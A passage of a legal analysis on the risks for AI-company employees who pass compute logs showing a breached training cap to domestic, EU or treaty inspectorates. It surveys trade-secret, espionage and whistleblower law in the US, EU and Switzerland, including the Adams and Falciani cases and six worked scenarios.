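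Sentences for economic espionage can be far longer than Ding's. Walter Liew, a California engineer, received 15 years in 2014. According to Sidley, he allegedly supplied DuPont's method for making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies under contracts worth about $28 million. Prosecutors also charged the companies, but dropped that case in July 2026, a week into the trial. Neither Ding's case nor Liew's involved a report of wrongdoing, so they are weak evidence of how a judge would sentence someone who made one.

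Department of Justice policy bars prosecutors from filing a charge under 18 U.S.C. § 1831 without approval from the head of the department's National Security Division. This requirement should stop a local prosecutor from bringing a weak case at a company's request. It is less reassuring for an employee whose report has embarrassed the government, because the official who decides works for that government.

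The employee's later conduct can lead to more charges. The Congressional Research Service notes that people accused of economic espionage are often also charged with acting as an unregistered foreign agent. That crime covers people who agree to work in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control. Sending one unsolicited report is unlikely to qualify, but collecting more logs at the ministry's request might.

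### Damages and injunctions

The company can sue under § 1836 whether or not prosecutors act. It can recover its actual loss plus any unjust enrichment not already counted in that loss, or a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what a willing buyer would have paid for permission. If the inspectorate has kept the logs confidential, no competitor has gained anything, and these measures may produce a small award.

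The company would probably try to claim a larger loss from the consequences of the report. If the inspectorate confirmed the breach and a customer canceled a $50 million contract, the company could claim that the employee's disclosure caused the loss. The employee would answer that the customer left because the company broke the cap, and that trade-secret law protects the value of keeping information from competitors, not the value of avoiding blame. A judge should find the employee's argument more persuasive, but § 1836 refers to actual loss caused by the misappropriation and does not draw this distinction.

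An injunction could matter more to the employee than damages. A court can forbid further disclosure and order steps to protect the secret, such as handing over every copy. Organisations created by treaty often have immunity from national courts, so the order might bind the employee but not the inspectorate. The inspectorate could then keep the logs and continue to ask questions, and the employee would risk being held in contempt of court for answering them.

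### Confidentiality agreements and *Cafasso*

A confidentiality agreement can cover information that is not a trade secret, such as a utilisation figure that the company left on an open dashboard. An employee might therefore show that the information is not a trade secret and still be liable for breach of contract. The US immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law, although Pircio avoided the contract claim in *FirstEnergy* because his agreement repeated the immunity.

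American judges can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy. They weigh the company's interest in enforcement against the strength of the policy and the harm enforcement would do to it. In *EEOC v. Astra* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a company from enforcing settlement terms barring employees from speaking to the federal agency investigating sexual harassment there. Such terms let employers pay witnesses to keep quiet, which prevents the agency from enforcing the law.

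The limits of this protection are clearest in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Mary Cafasso, a senior technologist at a defence contractor, believed the company was hiding new inventions in which the government had rights. After learning the company was eliminating her job, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. The files included other contractors' trade secrets, communications with the company's lawyers and a patent application under a government secrecy order. She sued under the False Claims Act, and the company made a claim against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

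The company won, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment. The judges saw some merit in a public-policy exception for people who collect evidence of fraud, but they did not need to decide whether to adopt one, because no reasonable version would cover copying on that scale. Anyone relying on such an exception would have to justify taking the documents as necessary to pursue their claim. Cafasso said she had been in a hurry, but the court did not accept that as a reason for copying whole categories of irrelevant files.

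This is hard on employees who have an afternoon to collect evidence before losing access, but the court's concern was legitimate because many of the files belonged to, or concerned, people who had nothing to do with the suspected fraud. The employee in the invented case should be able to meet the test, since the short extract from the logs would fit on one page and the employee could explain why the inspectorate needed each entry. Copying the whole log folder would risk the same result as in *Cafasso*.

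An employee who reports abroad faces a further obstacle, because the relevant policy in both cases was to get information to the American government. The employee would have to identify an American policy in favour of informing the foreign recipient. If the United States has ratified the treaty, its promise to cooperate with the inspectorate is good evidence of such a policy, even if the treaty is not directly enforceable in court. An employee who wrote to a government that was not a party to the treaty would have little evidence of one.

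### Property and computer-access claims

Conversion, the claim under which Loftus had to surrender his documents in *Unum*, is most useful to a company when an employee has taken something physical. Some judges doubt that copying a file deprives the company of its property, because the original stays in place. In states that have adopted it, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act also replaces many other claims based on misuse of a trade secret. Massachusetts had not yet adopted it when the court decided *Unum*. The Act does not replace contract claims or give anyone the right to keep a company laptop.

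The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to computers a crime and lets victims sue in some circumstances. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though his purpose was improper. An employee who opens the compute logs through their own account should therefore be safe under the federal Act, even if company policy forbids viewing them for that purpose. Someone who borrows a colleague's password or gets round an access restriction could still be liable.

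State law may be stricter. California's computer-crime statute applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system and takes or copies data without permission. The Ninth Circuit has read it to cover people who had a valid login. The statute is relevant to many AI companies because they keep their servers and staff in California.

### European crimes with a foreign element

In Europe, Article 5 blocks only civil remedies. Member states' criminal laws on trade secrets differ widely, as Dubey notes, and several punish a disclosure more severely when it crosses a border.

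| Law | What makes the disclosure more serious | Consequence | Connection to the national version of Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: § 23 of the Trade Secrets Act | The person knows that someone is to use the secret abroad | The maximum rises from three to five years | Direct, because the crime depends on a breach of the same Act |
| Austria: § 124 of the Criminal Code | The person gives up a secret for exploitation, use or other evaluation abroad | A separate and more serious crime | None in the text |
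| France: Article 411-6 of the Criminal Code | The recipient is a foreign power, company or organisation, and the disclosure could harm the nation's fundamental interests | Up to 15 years and a €225,000 fine | None in the text |

The German employee has the clearest protection. Under § 23, a disclosure is a crime only if it breaches a prohibition in § 4 of the same Act, and § 5 exempts legitimate disclosures of wrongdoing from those prohibitions. A judge who found that § 5 covered the report to Geneva would therefore have to acquit, even though the inspectorate was abroad. The crime also requires a particular aim, such as competing with the company, harming it or benefiting a third party. The employee could deny any such aim, but a prosecutor might argue that the inspectorate was the third party.

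Section 5's protection covers only the trade-secrets crime. It does not apply to the separate crime, under Germany's Criminal Code, of working for a foreign power's secret service against Germany, which can include passing on business information. The employee's liability therefore depends heavily on whether they wrote to an arms-control office or to an intelligence agency.

Austria's § 124 is more dangerous. It applies to anyone with a duty to keep a business secret, and "other evaluation" abroad seems to cover what an inspectorate does with compute logs. It makes no exception for revealing wrongdoing. A neighbouring section, on secrets learned during official inspections, excuses disclosures justified by a public interest, so a prosecutor could argue that the legislature deliberately left that excuse out of § 124. Prosecutors also don't need the company's consent to bring a case, whereas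 in Germany they usually need a complaint from the company or a special public interest.

The employee's main reply in Austria would be that one statute cannot punish a disclosure that another permits. Lawyers in German-speaking countries widely accept this principle, known as the unity of the legal order. The argument is stronger if the civil exception makes the disclosure lawful than if it only removes the company's remedy. The Directive allows either reading, since Article 5 requires courts to dismiss the application but does not describe the disclosure as lawful.

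France's civil exception applies in proceedings over the breach of a trade secret, not in prosecutions under Article 411-6. The Criminal Code has its own defence for whistleblowers who reveal a legally protected secret, but the disclosure must be necessary and proportionate and must follow the reporting procedures set by law. A report sent straight to a foreign ministry would be unlikely to meet the last condition. The employee could instead argue that one company's compute total does not affect the nation's fundamental interests, but a French government that treated AI as part of the country's economic and scientific potential would disagree.

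The Whistleblower Directive extends to criminal cases. People who report through its channels incur no liability "of any kind" for the report, including for breach of secrecy. An engineer in Vienna who sent logs to the AI Office in Brussels would literally be sending them abroad under § 124, but should have a complete defence if the report met the Directive's conditions. The engineer would not have that defence for sending the logs to Geneva.

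An employee who went outside those channels would have to rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Halet* is particularly useful here because it concerned a criminal conviction. National judges could apply the *Halet* test to a prosecution under § 124 or Article 411-6, and would probably be more receptive if the employee had sent a short extract to a competent inspectorate. Swiss judges could also apply it to prosecutions under Article 273 of their Criminal Code, which makes it a crime to pass business secrets to foreign recipients.

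Ireland appears to have no general crime of trade-secret theft, so the most serious threat to the employee in Dublin would be an American charge under § 1831. The United States would need Ireland to extradite the employee, and Irish courts normally require the conduct to be a crime in Ireland as well. That requirement could block extradition if the employee had used their own login and no Irish computer or fraud offence applied. The charge would remain open, however, and the employee could be arrested on entering the United States or a country more willing to extradite.

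## What happened when employees gave company records to outside authorities

Swiss police arrested Stanley Adams on 31 December 1974 as he crossed the border from Italy with his family. Adams had been an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, a drug company in Basel, and had given its internal papers to the European Commission. Switzerland did not belong to the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, but the two had a free-trade agreement that condemned the conduct he reported. His case is the closest precedent for an employee who sends compute logs to a treaty partner.

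### How Roche identified Adams

Adams wrote to the Community's competition commissioner on 25 February 1973, while he still worked at Roche. He marked the letter "personal and confidential", described several anti-competitive practices and asked the commissioner to keep his name out of the matter. He planned to leave Roche that summer and open a meat-processing business near Rome, after which he would testify on oath in any court. Fabri's *The Price of Whistle blowing* quotes Adams as saying he wanted neither a post nor compensation.

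In April Adams met two Commission officials in Brussels, and by July he had sent the Commission photocopies of many internal documents. These included 14 notes headed "Management Information" and a letter from the chairman to Roche's directors, according to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Stanley George Adams v Commission* (1985). Adams left Roche that October and moved to Italy the following spring.

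The officials waited for Adams to leave Roche before they approached the company. In October 1974 they visited its subsidiaries in Paris and Brussels and tried to obtain the company's own copies of the documents, which would have hidden that they already had a set. The staff denied knowing of the documents. The officials then covered the handwritten notes and other marks that might identify the source, and handed over copies of what Adams had sent. The staff confirmed that the documents were genuine.

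An authority that wants to punish a company cannot easily avoid showing it the evidence. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979), the European Court of Justice held that a company facing a fine must have the chance to comment on the documents used against it. A treaty inspectorate with similar rules that used an AI company's logs as evidence would at some point have to show them to the company.

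On 8 November a Swiss lawyer acting for Roche visited the Commission and offered a deal. If the Commission named its source, Roche would supply the data the investigators needed and would not seek a prosecution. Otherwise Roche would file a criminal complaint under Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code, which he explained to the officials. They thought he was bluffing, and the Commission refused on 6 December. Twelve days later the lawyer filed the complaint. He had worked out from the photocopies that Adams was the most likely source.

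The police held Adams alone and did not let him contact his family. They questioned his wife, who killed herself on 10 January 1975. He left prison on 21 March, after 80 days, on bail of 25,000 Swiss francs, which the Commission later refunded. That year, Time reported that two senior Community officials were also under threat of arrest if they entered Switzerland.

A Basel court convicted Adams in his absence on 1 July 1976 and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. The offences were persistent economic espionage under Article 273 and persistent betrayal of trade secrets under Article 162, according to Donnez's *Report on the Adams case* (1980), written for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Higher courts rejected his appeals in 1977 and 1978.

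The Basel court convicted Adams three weeks after the Commission had confirmed his report, and the Swiss Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. The Commission had found that Roche was abusing its dominant position in the vitamin market by requiring customers to buy all or most of their vitamins from it, or by giving them rebates for doing so. It fined Roche 300,000 units of account, about 1.1 million German marks. In 1979 the Court of Justice upheld almost all of the decision but cut the fine to 200,000 units, partly because Roche had agreed to change its contracts.

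### Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code

Unlike the US immunity, which lists the officials an employee may tell, Article 273 lists prohibited recipients. According to the English text in Lawbrary's *Art. 273 Industrial espionage*, it is a crime to give a manufacturing or trade secret to a foreign official agency, a foreign organisation, a private enterprise or their agents, or to try to obtain a secret for one of them. The maximum sentence is three years, but in serious cases the minimum is one year.

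Donnez traces the article to an emergency decree of August 1914, which Switzerland issued mainly to stop the German government from discovering its citizens' Swiss bank accounts. The article is still listed among the crimes against the state, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court has rejected the argument that prosecutors must therefore prove harm to Switzerland. Its ruling, summarised in datenrecht.ch's *BGE 98 IV 209*, held that economic spying for a foreign country at the expense of a company based in Switzerland always harms or threatens the state's interests indirectly, and that this is enough. The court also classed the crime as "abstract endangerment", so prosecutors need not show that the disclosure put anything in actual danger.

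A secret under Article 273 is any fact of economic life that someone has an interest "worthy of protection" in keeping secret. This test resembles the German requirement of a legitimate interest, but Swiss judges have mostly not read it to exclude evidence of wrongdoing. According to datenrecht.ch's *BGE 101 IV 312*, even conduct in breach of contract may deserve protection. In an older case, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court refused to exempt people who report ordinary smuggling to a foreign authority, and its earlier decisions had treated the truth of a report as irrelevant. The Basel court similarly held that Roche had a protectable interest in hiding its sales practices.

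The main limit on Article 273 is that the secret must have a connection with Switzerland, according to JAAC (1985), a collection of Swiss federal administrative decisions. The employee in Dublin who emails a Californian company's logs to Geneva would therefore probably not breach it, even though the inspectorate is in Switzerland. An engineer in Zurich would be at much greater risk if the logs belonged to a Swiss subsidiary. The engineer could argue that a body based in Geneva is not a "foreign organisation", but that would be hard to argue about an inspectorate that belongs to dozens of states.

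An employee who left Switzerland before sending company records to a foreign authority could still be breaking Swiss law. The law firm CMS describes a 2015 case about an Austrian who bought client data from a Swiss bank employee and sold it to German tax authorities for €2.5 million. The Austrian died during the investigation, and the heirs fought an order confiscating the money, arguing that everything had happened abroad. They lost because Swiss law punishes economic espionage wherever it takes place.

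Sending the logs from inside Switzerland may also break the neighbouring Article 271, which prohibits certain acts on behalf of a foreign state on Swiss territory. Omnilex's *Unauthorized transfer of client files to the US authority* summarises a ruling that these acts can include handing over documents that may lawfully leave Switzerland only on an official order. An engineer who answered an inspectorate's requests for more files could also face that charge.

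### The free-trade agreement as a defence

The 1972 agreement between Switzerland and the Community gave Adams an argument that most people who report abroad lack. Article 23 declared abuse of a dominant position incompatible with the agreement if it could affect trade between the two sides. Article 27 required both to give a joint committee "all relevant information" about such practices and help to eliminate them.

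The Legal Affairs Committee concluded that Switzerland had failed in its obligations, because it had promised to help stop the abuse and then punished Adams, who had revealed it. The committee pointed out that treaties form part of Swiss law and take precedence over earlier statutes, yet the courts had looked only at the Criminal Code. It added that a 1934 law would have allowed the Swiss government to decline to prosecute Adams.

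This is a convincing complaint against the Swiss government, but it would have been a weaker defence for Adams in court. The agreement required its two parties to share information with the joint committee, whereas Adams was a private person who wrote to the Commission. Donnez accepted that the judges had only applied the code and that it was up to Switzerland to change it. As in *Medellin*, governments had made a commitment to each other that did not clearly change the law for individuals.

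An AI treaty could easily have the same defect. If it required each country to share evidence of unlawful training runs but did not mention employees, a prosecutor could argue that only the government was allowed to share that evidence.

Adams also could not force anyone to use the agreement's own procedure. In a second judgment, in November 1985, the Court of Justice held that the decision whether to refer a matter to the joint committee was essentially political and that an individual could not challenge it (*Adams v Commission*, Case 53/84).

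### What the Commission owed its source

Adams had more success with his claim for damages in Case 145/83. The Community's founding treaty required officials to protect confidential information, "in particular" information about businesses. The Court held that the duty also covered information from individuals, especially those who volunteered it and asked for anonymity. An institution that accepts information on that condition must honor the condition. The duty continued after Adams left Roche, and his offer to testify in court did not release the Commission from it.

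The Commission had directly confirmed Adams's identity only once, when a senior official spoke to Roche's lawyer in February 1975. The Court did not hold the Commission liable for this, because Adams had already admitted to the police that he was the informant and had arranged for an anonymous letter asking the Commission to help him. The Court was more critical of the visits to the subsidiaries, because the officials did not know how Roche circulated its papers, could not be sure that covering the marks would be enough, and should have consulted Adams. But it left open whether this alone would have made the Commission liable.

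The Commission's decisive failure was not warning Adams after the lawyer's visit on 8 November. From then on it knew that Roche was determined to find the source and intended to file a criminal complaint, and it had 53 days to warn him before his arrest. Officials testified that Adams had left no address, but his first letter had mentioned the business near Rome, and the Commission did not try to find him.

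The Court then halved his damages because he had also been careless. He had not warned the Commission that Roche might trace the documents to him, had not asked how the investigation was going, and had returned to Switzerland without checking whether it was safe.

Fabri calls the Court's decision to halve Adams's damages outrageous. He argues, rightly, that an informant gains no official status in an investigation and no right to follow it, so the Court was in effect penalising Adams for failing to pester the officials. The Court's reasoning about the documents was stronger, since Adams knew far better than anyone in Brussels who at Roche had received each one. But only the Commission knew about the lawyer's threat, the one fact that would have kept Adams out of Switzerland, so an equal division of blame seems hard on him.

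The Commission made a voluntary payment of £25,000 to Stanley Adams in May 1980, according to Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament. Hansard's *Mr Stanley Adams* shows that the two sides had still not settled the damages in July 1986, more than 13 years after his first letter.

The judgment helps anyone who reports to the AI Office, because the office is part of the Commission and the EU's treaties still contain the duty of confidentiality. It helps someone who reports to a treaty inspectorate much less. Adams could sue because the Community had a court with power to award damages against its institutions. If an inspectorate that is immune from national courts exposed a source just as carelessly, the source might have nowhere to sue.

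### The Swiss bank-data cases

Later prosecutions under Article 273 have mostly involved banks. Hervé Falciani, an IT worker at HSBC's private bank in Geneva, downloaded details of 130,000 accounts, according to The Independent's *Hervé Falciani*, and passed client data to the French authorities. His trial began without him in October 2015 on charges of illegally obtaining data, economic espionage, and breaching business and banking secrecy (Associated Press' *Swiss trial begins in absentia for former HSBC employee* (2015)).

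The Federal Criminal Court convicted Falciani only of the espionage charge and sentenced him to five years. The conviction was for an attempt, as the Swiss Federal Supreme Court recorded in a later case, but most press reports left this out. LawInside's *Arrêt Falciani* explains that the charge of stealing data failed because that crime requires the data to be specially protected against access, and the bank's internal rule against extracting data did not count as such protection.

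In the other case, the same court sentenced a former UBS banker, called René S. in court documents, to 40 months in 2019 for economic espionage, money laundering and illegal possession of ammunition. The judges cleared him of breaching banking secrecy, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss court finds former banker guilty of selling client data*. He denied wrongdoing, and observers noted that the evidence was largely circumstantial. The Federal Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal in May 2022, according to Reuters' *Ex-UBS banker loses appeal over selling client data to Germany*.

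| | Adams | Falciani | René S. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Internal papers on Roche's vitamin sales | Data on HSBC clients | Data on UBS clients |
| Recipient | European Commission | French authorities | German tax authorities |
| Money | He asked for none | HSBC's lawyer said he acted out of greed | The courts found that he sold the data |
| Conviction | Economic espionage and betrayal of trade secrets | Attempted aggravated economic espionage | Economic espionage, money laundering and an ammunition offence |
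| Sentence | One year, suspended | Five years | 40 months |

Falciani and René S. were both acquitted of a secrecy charge but still received long sentences for espionage. The acquittals may have had reasons particular to each case, but they illustrate the risk that an employee cleared of breaching secrecy can still be convicted because the recipient was foreign. That risk also exists in the United States, where an unpaid report abroad fits the crime of economic espionage better than ordinary trade-secret theft.

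The bankers' cases are weaker precedents than Adams's for someone who exposes a false compute declaration. The bankers' records were mainly about clients, whose privacy the courts also had to consider, and René S. sold his records. If an engineer sent an inspectorate a one-page extract without being paid, a judge could treat the case differently, although the wording of Article 273 does not require this.

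### Whether the recipients could use the records

All the recipients got something from the records, and they kept the information even when the source was punished. The Commission obtained a decision against Roche, and governments recovered about £500 million in unpaid tax with Falciani's help, according to The Independent.

It is less clear how far an authority may rely on records that an employee disclosed illegally. In *Hoffmann-La Roche*, Roche first argued that the Commission had obtained the documents unlawfully, but it withdrew the objection and itself filed the documents with the Court, so the judges never had to decide the point. An AI company could therefore still raise the same objection before an inspectorate.

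France asked Switzerland, under a treaty between the two countries, for further details on a married couple who appeared in the HSBC files. Swissinfo's *Bank data transfer blocked for stolen Falciani files* reports that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court blocked the transfer because Switzerland could not give such assistance on the basis of data obtained by breaking Swiss law.

This could be a serious problem for an AI treaty. In the invented case, the utilisation figure might give an inspectorate good reason to suspect a breach, but the inspectorate would probably still need permission from the company's home state to examine the data centre. If that state could refuse because the first clue was disclosed illegally, the employee would have taken a great risk to little effect.

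### Whether the recipients protected the source

The Commission refused to name Adams, but this did little to protect him once Roche had the photocopies. Compute logs could be just as easy to trace. If each team sees a slightly different dashboard, the choice of entries in an extract may identify the sender even if the extract has no identifying marks. Adams's experience suggests that an employee should tell the recipient exactly who else has seen each record, and that the two should agree in advance on what the recipient may show the company.

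Living outside Switzerland protected Falciani, as it had protected Adams until he crossed the border. Swissinfo's *Falciani lands five-year jail sentence* describes Falciani as a fugitive in his native France and says it was doubtful that he would serve any of the sentence. People who stay out of Switzerland are also helped by the fact that economic espionage counts as a political offence, for which mutual legal assistance between states is not available (Kindler, 2022).

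An employee cannot tell from these cases how often a report abroad ends in prosecution. The cases reached the courts because someone identified the source or at least found a suspect. If an authority keeps its informant anonymous and uses the tip only to decide where to inspect, there may be no trial and no public record.

### Why no court tested the exceptions

None of the three defendants could have relied on the US immunity or Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. Adams and Falciani stood trial before either existed. René S. stood trial after the deadline for transposing the Directive, but Switzerland is not in the EU, and Article 5 applies only to civil claims. Swiss law offered no obvious equivalent. datenrecht.ch's *BGE 104 IV 175*, the headnote of a 1978 ruling on Articles 273 and 162, lists mistakes of law and fact among the issues decided but does not mention a public-interest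 defence. Falciani called it "ridiculous" that the court did not recognise him as a whistleblower.

Adams tried to rely on freedom of expression. In May 1982 he complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Strasbourg court. It rejected the complaint as too late, so neither body decided whether his conviction was lawful. He later argued that the European Commission should have told him in time that he could complain to Strasbourg. The Court of Justice disagreed, because he had chosen his own lawyers and the European Commission had only paid them.

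If Roche were a German company and sued Adams in Germany today, he would probably win. He revealed illegal conduct, asked for no money and went to an authority that could stop it, which closely fits Article 5(b) and the German law implementing it. He might not need either provision, since the Whistleblower Directive covers reports to the Commission about breaches of EU competition law. The US immunity would almost certainly not protect an American employee who sent the same papers to the Commission.

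Swiss law has changed much less. An engineer in Zurich who reported a false compute figure through the Commission's AI Act tool would be giving a business secret to a foreign institution, as Adams did, and Article 273 still forbids that. EU whistleblower law would not bind the Swiss court. The engineer's best defence would be Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as the Strasbourg court applied it in *Halet*. A lawyer would need to raise it from the start and meet the deadline for applying to Strasbourg.

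## Choosing a route in six worked cases

An employee's legal position depends mostly on who receives the records first. Six versions of the invented case illustrate this. In each, the company is Californian and declared its false total of 8 × 10²⁵ operations to the US Department of Commerce, which passed it to the inspectorate. It gave the same figure to its investors and the EU's AI Office. The United States has ratified the treaty, but Congress has not enacted the cap. The employee opened the logs with an ordinary work account and has not asked for payment.

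In cases 1 to 5, the employee sends a one-page extract showing the number of chips, the dates, the utilisation figure and the job names. In case 6, they send no records. These cases are general analysis. Changing one fact can reverse the result, so a real employee needs a lawyer's advice before copying or sending anything.

| Case | Trade secret? | Governing law | Exception | Remaining exposure |
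|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US employee to a US agency, through a lawyer | Probably, at least the utilisation figure and job names | US federal and state law | US immunity | Contract and property claims, and possibly a slow lawsuit |
| 2. US employee to the EU AI Office | As in case 1 | US federal and state law | None that is reliable | Damages, an injunction and contract claims, with some risk of prosecution |
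| 3. US employee to a rival government | As in case 1 | US federal and state law | None that is reliable | Civil claims and a serious risk of an economic espionage charge |
| 4. US employee to the treaty body | As in case 1 | US federal and state law | None that is reliable | Civil claims, and a possible espionage charge that depends on who controls the body |
| 5. Paris employee of a US group to the treaty body | Probably, under French law too | Probably French law in a French court, and perhaps US law as well | French version of Article 5 | A US lawsuit or charge, and contract claims |
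| 6. US employee tells the treaty body only that the run exceeded the cap | Doubtful | US federal and state law | None needed if it is not a trade secret | Contract claims and dismissal |

### Case 1: a US agency, through a lawyer

The US immunity covers both the employee's disclosure to the lawyer and the lawyer's disclosure to the agency, mainly because nobody else receives the extract. The same was true in *FirstEnergy*, where Pircio won. This is the most certain of the six answers, although a judge may not dismiss the company's claim quickly.

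The employee also has a suspected violation of law to report, because the company gave the false total to a federal department.

The choice of agency affects what happens if the company retaliates. Under 15 U.S.C. § 78u-6, an employer may not dismiss or demote someone for lawfully giving the SEC information about a breach of securities law. An employee who wins a retaliation claim gets their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. The employee in this case could qualify if the false figure was important enough to investors to breach securities law, but they would have to report to the SEC in the way its rules require. A report to the Department of Commerce alone would not be enough.

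### Case 2: the EU AI Office

The AI Office accepts reports from people outside the EU. However, a California-based employee who uses its channel gets no EU protection against retaliation, as *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains. It was written by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advised on the channel's policies. Koivula and Koch's guide to the EU rules adds that protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, not on the person's citizenship. Someone who works in California under a Californian contract would therefore get none.

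The US immunity almost certainly fails because the AI Office's staff are not American officials. Prosecutors still seem unlikely to charge an employee for an unpaid report to a friendly regulator, though nothing in the economic espionage statute rules it out. They would have to argue that the office is a "foreign instrumentality" or that the employee knew European governments would benefit.

According to AIWI, American insiders might still gain protection through the SEC if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure. The SEC rules protect people from punishment for telling the SEC, but they do not make it lawful to send the same information to authorities in Brussels.

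The AI Office may offer more practical than legal protection. AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and that the office will not share identifying information with third parties without the whistleblower's consent. This makes the company less likely to identify the employee, but does not give the employee a defence if it does.

### Case 3: a rival government

An employee who knowingly sends the extract to a rival government probably commits economic espionage. The deciding fact is that the employee knows the government will benefit, even if it only gains leverage in negotiations. This answer is fairly certain.

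Some proposed treaties would strengthen the employee's argument that the rival government was already entitled to this evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would support each country's own efforts to check the other. A foreign ministry that collected evidence about an American company would then be doing the kind of checking the treaty supports. But a treaty can allow for governments gathering evidence about each other without permitting their citizens to supply it, so the employee would still be taking a very large risk.

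### Case 4: the treaty body

Sending the extract to the inspectorate also falls outside the US immunity, and this is nearly as certain as in case 3. The risk of prosecution is harder to judge. It depends on who controls the inspectorate and whether the employee knows that member governments will see the logs.

The treaty's design could decide this. Scher and colleagues propose starting with an executive council of the United States and China, which could admit other members later. If the inspectorate reported to that council, prosecutors could argue that China substantially controlled it.

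### Case 5: an employee in Paris

The employee in Paris has a good defence in France. They would reveal a false declaration to a body set up to investigate such declarations, and the French version of Article 5 does not restrict who may receive the report. A French court would probably apply French law if the employee worked for a French subsidiary, though the American parent could argue that it suffered its loss in California.

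The employee's overall position depends on the disclosure's connection with the United States. If the employee is an American citizen, or downloaded the parent company's logs from a Californian server, the company can also sue under American law, where the French exception is no defence. An American parent's logs may well be on an American server. The answer is therefore fairly certain for a lawsuit in Paris, but not for the employee's position overall.

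The employee could avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting the false figure to the AI Office or a French authority first. If the company then dismissed them, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive would require a court to presume retaliation unless the company proved that it had justified grounds. The Directive also requires member states to provide free, independent advice on reporting. For employees in France, Koivula and Koch recommend the Défenseur des droits, a public authority that supports whistleblowers and directs them to the right office.

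Some commentators expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the AI Office opened its own channel. The Directive now protects reports to national authorities and the AI Office on the same terms. An employee who reported to the AI Office would still be exposed in the United States if American law applied.

### Onward transfer

Employees may be able to get evidence to a foreign authority without sending it themselves. In an onward transfer, the employee reports to a domestic authority, which decides whether to pass the report abroad. The SEC already has this power under § 78u-6(h) of the U.S. Code, in three steps:

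1. The employee reports to the SEC, which the US immunity covers.
2. The SEC decides whether sharing the information is necessary to carry out the securities laws and protect investors.
3. If so, the SEC may give the information to a foreign securities or law-enforcement authority, after deciding what assurances of confidentiality to require.

The employee makes only the domestic disclosure. The SEC is responsible for the transfer, and the trade-secret statute exempts lawful government activity. The information the SEC holds also remains confidential after the transfer. For an American employee, this route is much safer than sending the same page to Geneva.

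Reporting through the SEC carries confidentiality risks. American authorities that receive the information from the SEC must follow the statute's confidentiality rules, but foreign ones need only follow the assurances the SEC has obtained, as the SEC rule published by FindLaw confirms. The SEC may share information that could identify the whistleblower, and the statute does not require it to ask for consent. A whistleblower worried about an outcome like Adams's should have their lawyer raise this with the SEC at the start.

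The financial reward also excludes money collected by foreign authorities. A whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful SEC case with sanctions above $1 million, or in certain related American cases. If the SEC collected $20 million over the false compute figure, the employee could receive $2 million to $6 million. If a foreign authority then used the same evidence to collect $100 million, the employee would receive nothing more.

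The SEC's power would need changes to fit an AI treaty. A treaty inspectorate is not a securities authority, and it is probably not a law-enforcement authority either. In addition, the SEC could share the logs only to serve the securities laws, and sharing them would be hard to justify on that ground if the company had told its investors the truth and deceived only the inspectorate.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, similarly lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Here too, an inspectorate that belongs to many states may not count as one country's regulator.

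When the information comes from a whistleblower, EU law also lets a national authority disclose trade secrets only as far as "proper follow-up" requires. Asking the inspectorate's engineers to check the total could qualify. Sending the logs only to help the inspectorate enforce the treaty would be harder to justify, because the report concerned a breach of EU law. The authority also generally needs the employee's explicit consent to disclose anything that could identify them. This protects the employee better than the SEC's rule, which leaves that decision to the agency.

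### When the home government will not act

Onward transfer works only if the domestic authority is willing to send the evidence. A government that helped the company exceed the cap could ignore the report, delay the transfer until the model was in use, or warn the company. The SEC shares information at its own discretion, so the employee cannot force it to send the evidence.

The Whistleblower Directive's rule on going public gives European employees a partial remedy. The US immunity has no similar rule, so waiting a year for an agency to act gives an American employee no additional right to contact the inspectorate.

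An American employee could try a different official. The immunity covers state as well as federal officials, and a state government may have different interests from the federal government. In November 2025, AIWI expected California's attorney general to open a whistleblower channel under the state's AI law, SB 53. The attorney general could investigate a breach of Californian law but might not be able to send the logs to Geneva, because foreign relations are mainly a federal matter. A member of Congress is probably also a "government official" under the immunity and could question the department publicly without releasing the records.

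None of this helps much against a government that is actively looking for the source. Ordinary tools for private communication do not protect someone whose computer the state has compromised or who is under video surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty should instead require companies to send relevant employees regularly to a building that inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so the company could not identify the whistleblower by the length of the visit. Without such a treaty, an employee whose government is complicit may have to choose between staying silent and accepting serious legal risk.

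### Case 6: a statement without records

Suppose the American employee tells the inspectorate only that the company's latest run exceeded the cap. Even a memorised fact can be a trade secret, and whether this one qualifies depends on whether competitors would learn anything useful from it. They would learn that the run used more than 10²⁶ operations, which they might have guessed from the size of the cluster, but nothing about how the company trained the model.

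The statement is therefore probably not a trade secret, but this is only moderately certain because an American judge might still decide that the value of hiding a breach supports treating it as one. If it is not a trade secret, a claim for misappropriation fails, and a charge of economic espionage should fail too. The company could still sue over the confidentiality agreement or dismiss the employee.

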